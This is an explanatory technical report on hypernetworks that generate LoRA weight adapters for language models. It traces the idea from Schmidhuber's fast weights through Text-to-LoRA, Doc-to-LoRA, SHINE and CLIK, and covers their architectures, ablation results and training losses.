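# Hypernetworks that generate weights for language models

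## What is a hypernetwork, and why use one to adapt a language model?

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. The idea dates from the early 1990s and the name from 2016. Since 2025, several research groups have used hypernetworks to adapt large language models. The hypernetwork takes a task description, a document or a user profile as input and outputs a small set of changes to the language model's weights. The original weights stay the same, and each new case doesn't require a separate training run.

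Whether a hypernetwork is worth using to adapt a language model depends on the resources that the alternatives require. Understanding those requirements takes a rough idea of what weights are.

### Weights, forward passes and transformer layers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Most weights sit in matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x (a vector) by a matrix W and passes the result to the next step, often through a simple non-linear function. Running the calculation once from input to output is called a forward pass. To find good weights, a training program runs a forward pass, measures the error, uses the gradient to work out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times, sometimes far more, so a single forward pass takes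 much less computation than a training run.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two parts. The first part is attention, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes compactly. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one (the "softmax" step), and uses these numbers to take a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix then projects the result. The second part, the feed-forward block, passes each token's vector through two more matrices with a non-linear function between them, though many recent designs use three matrices.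 A layer therefore has six or seven large matrices, and adapting a model through its weights means changing some of them.

To use attention, a language model must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. This memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of the length.

### The usual ways to adapt a model

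Prompting is the easiest method to set up. The user puts instructions, a few examples or a document such as a contract in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change. It requires no training, but for every question the model has to process the added text or keep its stored keys and values in memory, and the effect ends when the text is removed. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, call in-context learning "transient and memory-intensive" and add that output quality tends to fall as the context gets longer.

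Retrieval is a form of prompting in which a search system picks passages from a collection of documents that seem relevant to the question and pastes them into the prompt. The collection can be far too large to fit in any prompt. Every question requires a search, and the model must also process the retrieved passages. If the search misses the right passage, that passage never reaches the model.

Fine-tuning does the work of adaptation before the model is used. The developer collects examples of the behaviour they want and continues training the model on them, after which it needs no extra text in its prompt. But each new case needs its own dataset and training run, and another run when the information changes. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, takes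 up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred adapted versions would take up 35 terabytes.

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy that is now standard and that nearly all the hypernetworks in this field build on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and learns only a correction, in the form of a product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. The pair A and B is a LoRA adapter. A reduces an input vector x to r numbers, and B turns those into d numbers, so the correction can respond to at most r directions of the input. This restriction is severe, but it allows the adapter to have far fewer entries than W. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it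 has 98,304.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and in their GPT-3 experiments a rank of one or two could be enough. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. With rank 4 and corrections only to the query and value matrices, the file for one adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapters plus the shared model take up about 354 gigabytes.

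An operator can also add the correction to W in advance. The adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting the correction restores the original. However, a merged model carries only one adapter at a time, which makes it awkward to serve users with different adapters in the same batch. Unmerged adapters can differ from request to request, but they require a little extra computation.

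LoRA makes the result of fine-tuning small, but finding A and B still takes a training run, for which someone has to choose a dataset and settings. A hypernetwork replaces this training run.

### The definition, and an example small enough to check

Write the language model as f(x; W), where x is the prompt and W stands for all the weights. This is the base model. A hypernetwork H has weights of its own, φ, and reads a conditioning input c, for example a document. The adapted model computes

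f(x; W + H(c))

W stays frozen, and training changes only φ. Charakorn and colleagues define their system this way, with H(c) consisting of a pair of matrices, A and B, for every layer they adapt. *Code2LoRA* (2026), a system that reads a whole code repository to adapt a programming model, uses the same LoRA formula. It generates both matrices and applies the formula to all seven matrix types in the layer.

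More generally, a hypernetwork can produce all the weights of the second network, as in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026). In that paper, training looks for the φ that minimises the average error over many combinations of conditioning input, question and correct answer. Producing every weight is impractical for a language model with billions of them, so H produces only a small correction to a frozen W. H can still learn in the same way from how well the adapted model answers, because the error signal travels back through the frozen base model into H.

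A 2×2 example shows the mechanism. Let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), let A be the row (0, 1), and let α/r equal 1. The hypernetwork takes a single number z as its conditioning input and outputs the column B(z) = (z, 0). The product B(z)A then has rows (0, z) and (0, 0), so the adapted matrix W′ has rows (1, z) and (0, 1).

At z = 0 the correction is zero, so the input (1, 1) gives (1, 1), as before. At z = 2 the rows of W′ are (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the same input gives (1 + 2, 1) = (3, 1). The weights changed without any training between the two cases, because the same fixed rule computes them from z.

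Two more features of the toy example carry over to real hypernetworks. First, a rank-one correction has no effect on inputs with no component along its one input direction. Here A uses only the second coordinate, so the input (1, 0) gives (1, 0) whatever z is. Second, the rule returns an adapter for any z, sensible or not. At z = 100, the input (1, 1) gives (101, 1), and the formula W + H(c) includes no check for conditioning inputs unlike those in training.

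### From fast weights to hypernetworks

The first version of this idea was called fast weights. Schmidhuber (1992) proposed it in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* as an alternative to recurrent networks, which handle sequences by feeding their own earlier state back in. The paper's abstract describes two networks without such feedback, the first of which learns to produce "context dependent weight changes" for the second. The first network's weights change slowly, through training, while the second's can change at every time step and so act as a short-term memory.

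*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a test in which a simulated driver parks in one of three slots, leaves for a while, and must then find the car. The slow network receives a brief signal indicating the slot, along with three inputs of random noise. The fast network has a single input, which stands for the question "where is my car?", and three outputs, one per slot. It can store the answer only in its three weights, which the slow network must set. The two networks learned the task within 6,000 time steps.

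The same paper describes a problem that still dominates hypernetwork design. If the slow network has one output for every weight of the fast network, its output layer becomes enormous. Schmidhuber suggested using one output for each unit where a connection starts and one for each unit where a connection ends, and changing each weight by the product of its two outputs. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix then needs 2,000 outputs instead of a million. This change is a rank-one correction BA in the LoRA formula, which was published about thirty years later.

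Irie and Gershman, who regard "hypernetworks" as a later brand name for the core concept behind fast weights, also connect that concept to attention. Without the softmax step, attention is exactly a fast-weight system, in which each token adds the product of its value and its key to a matrix, and later queries read from that matrix. The equivalence does not hold for real language models because they keep the softmax, which makes them much better at picking one item out of many. Still, it suggests that putting a text in the prompt and writing it into the weights are more similar than they look.

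The modern name comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016). Ha, Dai and Le trained the hypernetwork and the main network together by gradient descent, at a scale where the results were competitive. The paper credits Schmidhuber with the earlier concept. It uses the name for two quite different kinds of hypernetwork, and the distinction matters for the rest of this report.

### Reading a layer index, or reading an input

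Ha and colleagues' "static" hypernetwork takes a short learned vector representing a layer of the main network and outputs that layer's weights. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 weights used a vector of 4 numbers to generate a layer of 12,544 weights. The digit network reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, one hypernetwork generated 36 layers of an image classifier. This cut the number of trained weights from 2.24 million to 0.15 million but raised the error rate from 5.66% to 7.23%.

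A hypernetwork that reads only a learned vector for each layer lets layers share weights, but it does not adapt the model to new tasks or documents. Once training ends, the layer vectors are fixed and so are the generated weights, so one could compute them once and discard the hypernetwork. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) counts such sharing among the main attractions of hypernetworks, especially where data is scarce, but warns that the benefits depend on the application. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gębala, 2026) applies the same approach to RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, generating LoRA adapters with a hypernetwork that reads only a learned vector for each target matrix. A paper with "hypernetwork" in its title may therefore describe a system that cannot take in a new task or document.

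The "dynamic" hypernetwork of Ha and colleagues adjusts the main network's weights at each step of a sequence, based on the current input and the main network's state. Generating whole matrices took too much memory, so the practical version only rescales the rows of a fixed matrix. On a standard test of predicting the next character, it scored 1.265 bits per character (lower is better) with 4.91 million weights. The plain recurrent network scored 1.312 with 4.25 million, and a larger one scored 1.306 with 6.57 million. Layer normalisation, a much simpler technique, got the plain network to 1.267. The result is therefore decent evidence that generated weights work, but it gives little reason to think they were necessary for this task.

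The hypernetworks that adapt language models developed from this second kind. Their conditioning input c is a text, and a new text gives a new adapter.

### Two things a hypernetwork is easily confused with

An operator with a library of trained LoRA adapters can pick one for each request, by hand or with a small routing network. Like a hypernetwork, this changes the model's weights to suit the request, but the operator can use only the adapters in the library and perhaps blends of them. Each adapter also needs its own training run and storage. A hypernetwork stores no finished adapters and can generate new ones, though their quality has to be tested. Some systems combine the two approaches. In *MoEGen* (2026), a router chooses among compact codes and a shared hypernetwork turns the chosen codes into adapters, which avoids storing a full adapter for every expert.

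The other related method is test-time training, where a program takes gradient steps on the material at hand while the model is in use. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods change weights at the moment of use, but test-time training finds the change by gradient descent, while the hypernetwork predicts it in one forward pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes the same distinction between a forward pass and a "gradient search". The search is slower, but it has the clear advantage of measuring the error on this particular case at every step, so the program can keep going until the error is small. A single forward pass includes no such check, so the quality of the adapter depends entirely on what the hypernetwork learned beforehand from other cases.

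### Paying once

Amortised adaptation means meta-training a hypernetwork once, over many tasks or documents, so that each later adaptation takes one forward pass. The meta-training takes a lot of compute, so this approach saves compute overall only when there are enough later adaptations to make up for it.

Developers say they use hypernetworks to simplify adaptation. *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, an announcement from Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind two of the best-known systems, describes turning "a heavy engineering pipeline" into a single forward pass that takes little compute. The two systems differ mainly in their input. Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) takes a sentence or two describing a task, and Doc-to-LoRA takes a document.

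Hypernetworks also make adapters easier to update. *vSFT* (2026), which uses generated adapters to let an agent learn from spoken-style corrections, notes that people can store and edit adapters as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when needed. A firm with a thousand customers could keep a short profile of each. When a customer's preferences change, someone edits the profile, and the hypernetwork's next forward pass produces the new adapter. With ordinary LoRA, the same change would require new training data and another training run.

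This approach does tie the firm to one base model. The hypernetwork generates corrections for particular weight matrices holding particular values, so switching to a new base model generally means repeating the large initial meta-training run.

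## How can one network output millions of weights for another?

The size of the output layer, a problem in Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks, is still a problem when a hypernetwork generates LoRA adapters. An adapter has far fewer weights than the model but can still have millions, and an ordinary final layer that outputs them needs a separate weight for each pair of input and output numbers. That layer can be larger than the model being adapted.

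### The problem in numbers

Doc-to-LoRA, by Charakorn and colleagues, uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as a base model. In each of its 26 layers, the feed-forward block widens a token's vector from 2,304 numbers to 9,216, and a matrix called the down projection brings it back to 2,304. A rank-8 adapter for the down projection consists of two matrices, A with 8 × 9,216 = 73,728 entries and B with 2,304 × 8 = 18,432. That makes 92,160 entries per layer and 2,396,160 over all 26 layers.

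Suppose the hypernetwork condenses its conditioning input into a vector of 512 numbers, and a single linear output head (the final matrix, which turns that vector into the output) generates the whole adapter. The head needs 2,396,160 × 512 weights, or about 1.2 billion. That is nearly half as many as Gemma-2-2B has, even though the adapter covers only one matrix per layer.

The problem gets much worse with larger adapters. CLIK, the system in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, adapts all three feed-forward matrices in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, at rank 16. Each adapter has 21,233,664 entries. A single head that generated all of them from 512 numbers would need about 10.9 billion weights, compared with 4 billion in the base model.

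The system in *Code2LoRA* uses plain output heads. Its hypernetwork has about 340 million weights, almost all of them in the heads, and outputs only about 0.66 million numbers. The output is this small because the system generates one pair A and B for each type of matrix and uses the same pair in every layer. The drawback is that layer 3 and layer 30 get identical corrections even though they do different work.

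Systems that give each layer its own correction need another way to shrink the head. They mostly run a small head many times, with an extra input that indicates which piece of the adapter to generate.

### Text-to-LoRA: one small network, run once per piece

In Text-to-LoRA, a separate, ready-made embedding model converts the task description into one vector. The embedding model is gte-large-en-v1.5, according to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a newsletter article about the system. The hypernetwork joins this vector to two learned vectors, one for a layer of the base model and one for a type of matrix in that layer, such as the value matrix. A plain multi-layer network then turns the combined vector into A and B for that matrix. To get the adapter for another layer, the program swaps in that layer's vector and runs the same network again.

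The layer vectors serve the same purpose as those in Ha and colleagues' static hypernetwork. Text-to-LoRA adds the task vector, so the output changes with the task description.

Charakorn and colleagues note in their slides on Text-to-LoRA that most of the parameters still sit in the output layer, which is why they built three versions. A news report in The Decoder, *New method adapts language models without training*, gives their sizes. The large version has 55 million weights and outputs A and B at once. The medium version has 34 million and outputs the two matrices one at a time, using the same output layer for both. The small version has 5 million and outputs one rank at a time, meaning one row of A or one column of B.

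In the Gemma example, the head needs fewer weights when it outputs less per run. With a 512-number input, a head that outputs both matrices for one layer needs 92,160 × 512 weights, about 47 million. If it outputs A and B in separate runs, it only needs enough outputs for the larger matrix, which takes about 38 million weights. A head that outputs one row at a time needs 9,216 × 512, or about 4.7 million. The number of runs grows from 26 to 52 to 416, but the runs don't depend on each other, so the program can process them together as one batch. Charakorn and colleagues count this as a single forward pass.

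Because the runs are independent, each piece of the adapter is also generated without information about the others. *LatentSkill* (2026), which generates adapters for the skills of AI agents, lists this lack of interaction between layers as a limitation of Text-to-LoRA. Liu and colleagues add that everything has to pass through the narrow input of a small network, though they concede that a direct comparison with their own system is difficult because the tasks differ. One vector may well be enough for "solve primary-school maths problems step by step", but it is much less likely to be enough for a contract with two hundred separate facts.

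### Doc-to-LoRA: eight questions put to every layer

Doc-to-LoRA represents a document with a vector for every token. The frozen base model processes the document once, and the hypernetwork collects the activations, the vectors that each layer receives from the layer below. For a document of 1,000 tokens, Gemma-2-2B produces a table of 1,000 rows and 2,304 columns at each layer. The method needs no separate embedding model, and the vectors are already in a form that the base model uses.

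The hypernetwork must turn this table, whose length varies, into matrices of fixed size. Charakorn and colleagues use a method from the Perceiver, an earlier architecture. It works like ordinary attention, except that the queries are r learned vectors, where r is the rank of the adapter. These queries are the same for every document and don't come from its text. With r = 8, the output is eight vectors, whether the document has 100 tokens or 8,000.

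Two output heads finish the job. For each result vector i, one head writes row i of A, and the other writes column i of B. Writing aᵢ for the row and bᵢ for the column, the correction to the weight matrix is

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b₈a₈

so each learned query is responsible for one rank-one change. The main version repeats the cross-attention step eight times before the heads, and adapts only the down projection.

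This design makes the heads r times smaller. The same pair of heads processes all eight result vectors, so it outputs only 9,216 + 2,304 = 11,520 numbers at a time. Each layer has its own pair, and each result vector has 512 numbers, so the heads for all 26 layers take about 153 million weights, compared with 1.2 billion for the single large head. The layers share the rest of the hypernetwork, which brings the total to 309 million weights.

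Doc-to-LoRA can write the adapter for all layers at once, which is faster, or for one layer at a time, which takes less memory. The two modes are mathematically equivalent because no layer's correction depends on another's. Critics of the design object to this independence.

### SHINE: the base model does most of the work

SHINE, by Liu and colleagues, has no large output head. The base model produces as many numbers as the adapter needs, and a small transformer turns them into weights.

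The program first appends learned "memory tokens" to the document. Because these come after the text, they can gather information from all of it through attention. The base model's weights stay frozen, but while processing the document it uses a rank-128 adapter called the Meta LoRA, which meta-training has tuned to compress text into the memory tokens. After each layer, the program copies out the vectors at the memory positions.

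The number of memory tokens M follows from the size of the adapter:

M = ⌈rD/H⌉

Here H is the width of the base model's vectors, and D is the sum of the input and output widths of all the matrices in one layer, so each layer needs rD adapter entries. The brackets mean rounding up. For Qwen3-8B at rank 8, M is 148. Each layer supplies 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers, and the 36 layers together supply about 21.8 million, exactly as many as the adapter needs.

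These vectors form a grid with 36 rows for the layers and 148 columns for the memory tokens. A four-layer transformer processes the grid, alternating between attention among the 36 vectors for each memory token and attention among the 148 vectors for each layer. Letting each of the 5,328 vectors attend to every other would take much more computation; Liu and colleagues report that alternating reduces it by up to 90%. Finally, the program cuts each row into pieces and reshapes them into the A and B matrices for that layer.

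This design has "no bottleneck" only in the sense that the memory is as large as the adapter, so nothing has to be compressed between the two. M depends on the rank and the base model's dimensions, not on the document's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens has to fit into the same 148 positions as a text of 100 tokens.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* reports a version of SHINE for Qwen3-4B with 0.48 billion trained weights, including 0.26 billion in the Meta LoRA and 0.21 billion in the small transformer.

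### CLIK: the adapter as a sequence of tokens

CLIK also uses attention between the parts of the adapter, but it keeps the document at full length, with one vector per token. The frozen base model processes the text, and the hypernetwork computes each token's vector as a weighted average of that token's activations over all layers, with weights learned in meta-training.

The program then represents the adapter as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model represents a text. It divides each layer's A and B matrices into a total of 72 blocks of 16 × 512 entries and represents each block by four vectors of 2,048 numbers, which makes 288 vectors per layer and 10,368 for the whole adapter. At the start, these vectors contain only learned information about their position, namely which layer, which matrix and which part of that matrix they belong to. In each of 12 rounds of processing, they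 exchange information with their counterparts in other layers, then with the rest of their own layer, and then receive information from the document through cross-attention.

After the last round, one small head produces all the A entries and another produces all the B entries, 512 at a time. Only 6.5 million of CLIK's 1.01 billion trained weights are in the heads, position vectors and other small parts, whereas Code2LoRA has nearly all its weights in its heads. CLIK avoids such large heads but needs more computation, because all 10,368 vectors have to go through the entire network. Meta-training CLIK took about 39,000 GPU-hours, compared with 13,000 for a version of Doc-to-LoRA that the same team trained on the same data.

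Most of those 21.2 million entries hardly depend on the document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* describes an experiment that replaced parts of one document's adapter with the same parts of another's, then tested the model on questions about the first document. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are right) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer). On the reading test SQuAD, replacing the down projection's A lowered F1 only from 46.3 to 44.9, while replacing its B lowered F1 to 8.1.

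The team then built a version, CLIK-B, that generates only B for the down projection, which has 1.47 million entries. Ordinary training supplies the other matrices, which stay the same for every document. The output is 14 times smaller, and average F1 over six question-answering datasets fell modestly, from 30.0 to 26.4. The team warns that CLIK-B loses substantially more accuracy on instruction following and on material outside question answering.

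### Do the layers have to be generated together?

Liu and colleagues argue that layer-by-layer generation causes "blindness" to later layers. In Doc-to-LoRA, the correction for layer 5 depends on what the base model computed in the layers below it, and nothing from layer 20 can influence it. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient for an early layer travels back through all the later ones, so the early layer's update depends on them. SHINE's attention across layers lets information from deep layers reach shallow ones.

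*In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view and proposes a more efficient form of joint generation. It assigns one learned token to each combination of layer and matrix type, then runs these tokens through a transformer together with the user's instruction. The tokens can all attend to one another before a head turns each one into A and B.

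The argument is plausible, but separate generation could still work. Because meta-training scores the whole adapted model, the hypernetwork could learn fixed conventions that make separately generated corrections fit together, as machine parts made in different workshops do when they follow the same drawings. Experiments are needed to tell whether this happens in practice.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* has the most direct experiment. It removes one or both kinds of attention between parts of the adapter, widens the rest of the network to keep its size within 5% of the original, and trains each version on the same data.

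| Version of CLIK | SQuAD precision | SQuAD recall | SQuAD F1 | Average F1, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 39.4 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 30.0 |
| No attention across layers | 36.3 | 79.4 | 44.2 | 27.6 |
| No attention within a layer | 31.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 19.8 |
| Neither | 22.4 | 59.7 | 32.6 | 11.4 |

Interaction between the parts matters a great deal in this design. Attention within a layer adds about 10 points of average F1. Attention across layers, the disputed feature, adds only 2.4 points when attention within each layer is already present.

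The paper treats the version that has neither kind of attention as equivalent to earlier designs, and that version's score is close to the 13.6 of the retrained Doc-to-LoRA. But the two systems could easily score about the same for different reasons. CLIK cuts each matrix into small blocks, so without attention within a layer, it calculates different parts of the same row separately. In Doc-to-LoRA, one head generates the whole row from a single vector.

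SHINE's own ablation gives less support to joint generation than the paper's argument suggests. Liu and colleagues replaced the two layers of cross-layer attention in their small transformer with two more layers of attention within each layer. The full design learned faster at first, but both reached about the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Using memory vectors from only the last layer gave worse results. So information from every layer of the base model helped, but exchanging it between layers made little lasting difference. The test measured prediction during pretraining, and the results might have been different for question answering.

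Size doesn't explain CLIK's lead over Doc-to-LoRA. In the CLIK paper's experiments, enlarging Doc-to-LoRA from 0.89 to 1.01 billion weights raised its average F1 from 13.6 to 13.7. An enlarged SHINE reached 25.3. Training budget is not a good explanation either, since CLIK-B scored 26.4 and trained in fewer GPU-hours than any of these models.

Part of the gap between CLIK and the retrained Doc-to-LoRA comes from the form of the answers. The prompts asked for only the answer, and Doc-to-LoRA tended to write more. Its recall on SQuAD was 79.1, close to CLIK's 81.7, but its precision was 20.2, against CLIK's 39.4. On two other datasets its recall was higher than CLIK's. The adapters also differ in how much they store. On passages about invented people and places, CLIK answered 67.4% of questions correctly and Doc-to-LoRA 44.9%. It is harder to say which of the many differences between the two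 systems is responsible for this.

The ablations are good evidence for letting the parts of an adapter interact, but fairly weak evidence for the narrower claim about layers. They also suggest that building in more structure doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues restricted some of the attention in SHINE so that the vectors for an A matrix could communicate only with those for its partner B, training went faster at first but then fell behind the unrestricted version.

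### Joining adapters from several chunks

A long document raises a different problem. Doc-to-LoRA's eight learned queries always give a rank-8 adapter, which seems too little for a hundred pages, and the base model that reads the document has a limited context window of its own. Charakorn and colleagues therefore split the document into K chunks, of up to 8,000 tokens each in their main experiments, and generate a separate adapter for each. They then stack the A matrices on top of each other and place the B matrices side by side:

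A = [A₁; A₂; …; A_K]  and  B = [B₁ B₂ … B_K]

The semicolons mean that each matrix goes below the one before it. The combined A has rK rows and the combined B has rK columns, so the result is an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank rK. By the rules of matrix multiplication, each column of B meets only the row of A with the same number. The columns that came from chunk 1 therefore multiply only the rows that came from chunk 1, and so on:

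BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

The combined adapter makes exactly the sum of the changes that the separate adapters would make.

A small example with two rank-1 chunks confirms this. Let A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), and let B₁ be the column (2, 0) and B₂ the column (0, 3). Stacking gives an A with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a B with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the product BA has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). The sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is the same matrix.

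Adding the matrices, A₁ + A₂ and B₁ + B₂, would keep the rank at 1, but their product would differ from B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. The sums are the row (1, 1) and the column (2, 3), and their product has rows (2, 2) and (3, 3). The extra entries come from B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair the output of one chunk with the input pattern of the other. Stacking avoids these cross terms but makes the adapter larger. A document of 40,000 tokens takes five chunks, so in the Gemma example the adapter grows to rank 40 and about 12 million entries, while the hypernetwork stays the same size.

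Stacking has weaknesses that follow from the formula. A sum is the same in any order, so the combined adapter doesn't preserve the order of the chunks unless the text itself makes it clear. Because the hypernetwork processes each chunk alone, it can't link "she" in chunk 4 to a name that appears only in chunk 3. The sum also grows as chunks are added, and the corrections can begin to interfere with each other. Charakorn and colleagues trained with at most eight chunks, then tested whether the model could find one number in a long filler text. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40 chunks, then declined.

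SHINE-R, a variant of SHINE for long texts, takes the order of chunks into account. It processes them in sequence and generates two adapters for each. It combines one with the Meta LoRA, which changes how the base model reads the following chunks. It saves the other and stacks all the saved adapters at the end, as Doc-to-LoRA does. Later chunks can benefit from earlier ones, but the chunks can't be processed in parallel.

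### How often the weights change

These designs differ in how long an adapter stays in use. Text-to-LoRA generates one adapter per task, which can work for all later questions of that kind. Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and CLIK generate one per document and reuse it for every question about that document.

A conversation fits this scheme less well because the relevant text keeps growing. The CLIK team tried generating a new adapter at every turn from the document plus the conversation so far. This worked, but the hypernetwork had to reread everything each time. With a 2,048-token document, the fifth turn took 564 milliseconds, compared with 109 when the team kept the first adapter and put the conversation in the prompt.

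Updating the previous adapter using only the latest turn, without further training, gave an F1 of 25.2 on SQuAD, compared with 47.9 for full regeneration. *Encode Once, Answer Many* suggests several reasons, one of them mathematical. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, so many different adapters make the same change to the model. A network that has never learned to read adapters therefore can't rely on the same change always having the same weights. *vSFT*, by contrast, is designed mainly for repeated updates.

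The most extreme systems generate weights for every query. One of them, *MoEGen*, adapts the four attention matrices in each layer. A frozen sentence encoder turns the prompt into a vector, and for each attention matrix a router uses that vector to select two of eight "expert codes", which are learned lists of 32 numbers. The hypernetwork then builds a matrix A for each selected code. For every input position of the attention matrix, it joins the code to 32 learned numbers representing that position, and a small linear layer turns these 64 numbers into the 64 entries of A for that position. The final A is the average of the two matrices, weighted by the router. B comes from ordinary training and is the same for all prompts, which is the reverse of CLIK-B.

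The prompt affects this calculation only through the router. After training, each code always gives the same A for a given attention matrix, so an operator could compute all eight in advance, discard the hypernetwork, and get identical answers by blending two of them. MoEGen is therefore closer to a compactly stored library of adapters than to a system like Doc-to-LoRA, which can produce weights outside any fixed set of blends when given a new text. For an attention matrix with 4,096 inputs, MoEGen replaces the roughly 2.1 million entries of eight full A matrices with 131,072 position numbers.

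On eight tests of commonsense reasoning with LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, *MoEGen* reports an average accuracy of 87.9%, compared with 80.8% for a single ordinary LoRA adapter and 86.8% for the best competing method. One system trained on four medical and legal tasks together averaged 61.5, compared with 55.3 for the best competitor. The advantage is larger when the tasks have less in common, as expected if choosing a different blend for each prompt is what helps.

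*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a per-query system whose generator receives the query's text. The generator attends to the query's tokens separately for each combination of layer and matrix type, much as in Doc-to-LoRA, so it can pick out different words for each. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of A and B, so the system can sample several adapters for the same query.

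Generating weights for every query gives up the main saving of the per-document systems, since the hypernetwork has to run again for each request.

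## How is a hypernetwork trained?

A new hypernetwork starts with random weights, so the first adapters it generates are useless. Meta-training improves these weights, φ, by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad an adapter is. The loss can compare the adapter with one from ordinary fine-tuning, or compare the adapted model's answers with target answers. Comparing answers takes more computation per step but has worked better on new tasks. Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and most later systems use some form of it.

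In the formulas below, p(y | x; W) is the probability that a language model with weights W assigns to the answer y after the prompt x. The adapted model again has weights W + H(c).

### Copying stored adapters

Reconstruction training requires a library of finished adapters, each paired with a description of its task. The hypernetwork reads the description c, and the loss is the distance between its output and the stored adapter Δ:

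loss = |Δ − H(c)|

According to a summary by the Korean blogger chanmuzi, Text-to-LoRA used this version, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. Once the library exists, training takes little compute because the base model doesn't have to run.

Training a hypernetwork to reproduce existing adapters works well as compression. Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA on nine adapters for standard benchmarks, and the copies matched the originals on the corresponding test sets. The copies did better than the originals on two benchmarks where the originals had scored below the unadapted base model. According to chanmuzi, the team interprets this as a sign that imperfect copying acted as a form of regularisation, which reduces overfitting.

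New tasks are harder, partly because different pairs of A and B can have the same product. For example, (A, B) and (−A, −B) give the same adapted model because (−B)(−A) = BA. The average of these two pairs is a pair of zero matrices, which leaves the base model unchanged.

Suppose the library contains two adapters for nearly the same task, with nearly the same description, but their weights have opposite signs. The hypernetwork has to give almost the same output for both. Take one entry, stored as 3 in the first adapter and −3 in the second. With a squared loss, an output of 3 gives a total loss of 0 + 36 = 36 and an output of 0 gives 9 + 9 = 18, so training moves the output towards 0, which is useless. With an absolute loss, an output of 3 gives 0 + 6 = 6 and an output of 0 gives 3 + 3 = 6. Every value from −3 to 3 gives the same total, so training doesn't favour a working adapter over one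 that does nothing.

Two LoRA runs on the same data can easily produce matrices with opposite signs, because flipping the sign of the random starting A flips both final matrices. Each row of A can also flip together with its matching column of B, independently of the other pairs, and the pairs can be reordered. For a single weight matrix at rank 8, this gives 2⁸ × 8! = 10,321,920 versions of the same adapter, in addition to the continuous family that comes from multiplying by an invertible matrix R.

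*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same redundancy in whole networks, where swapping two neurons does not change the output as long as the next layer's weights are swapped too. Adapters for one frozen base model mostly avoid this neuron-order problem, because W fixes the order of the neurons. Different pairs of A and B can still give the same update, however, and this also affects networks that take adapters as input. *W2T* (2026), which tries to predict an adapter's accuracy from its weights alone, warns that a model trained on A and B may fit the particular factorisation instead of the update.

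A developer can partly fix this problem by starting every adapter in the library from the same random A, or by defining the loss on the products BA. The squared difference between two products requires little computation because the formula reduces to r × r matrices. Neither remedy helps when two training runs find different products that perform the same task equally well.

### Training on the answers

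End-to-end training does without stored adapters. The hypernetwork generates an adapter, the adapted model receives a question x from the task, and the loss depends on how likely it finds the correct answer y:

loss = −log p(y | x; W + H(c))

This is the ordinary language-model next-token loss, summed over the tokens of y. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to an adapted weight matrix, then the gradient is (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A. Training then updates the hypernetwork's weights so that it would generate a slightly better A and B.

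The pairs (A, B) and (−A, −B) now have the same loss because they give the same answers. The hypernetwork can learn to produce either one, and the loss doesn't push it towards their average. The drawback is that the base model has to run forwards and backwards at every training step.

Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA end to end and by reconstruction, and found that the end-to-end version generalised better. On benchmarks that neither version had trained on, it averaged 66.3 and the reconstruction version averaged 61.8, according to The Decoder.

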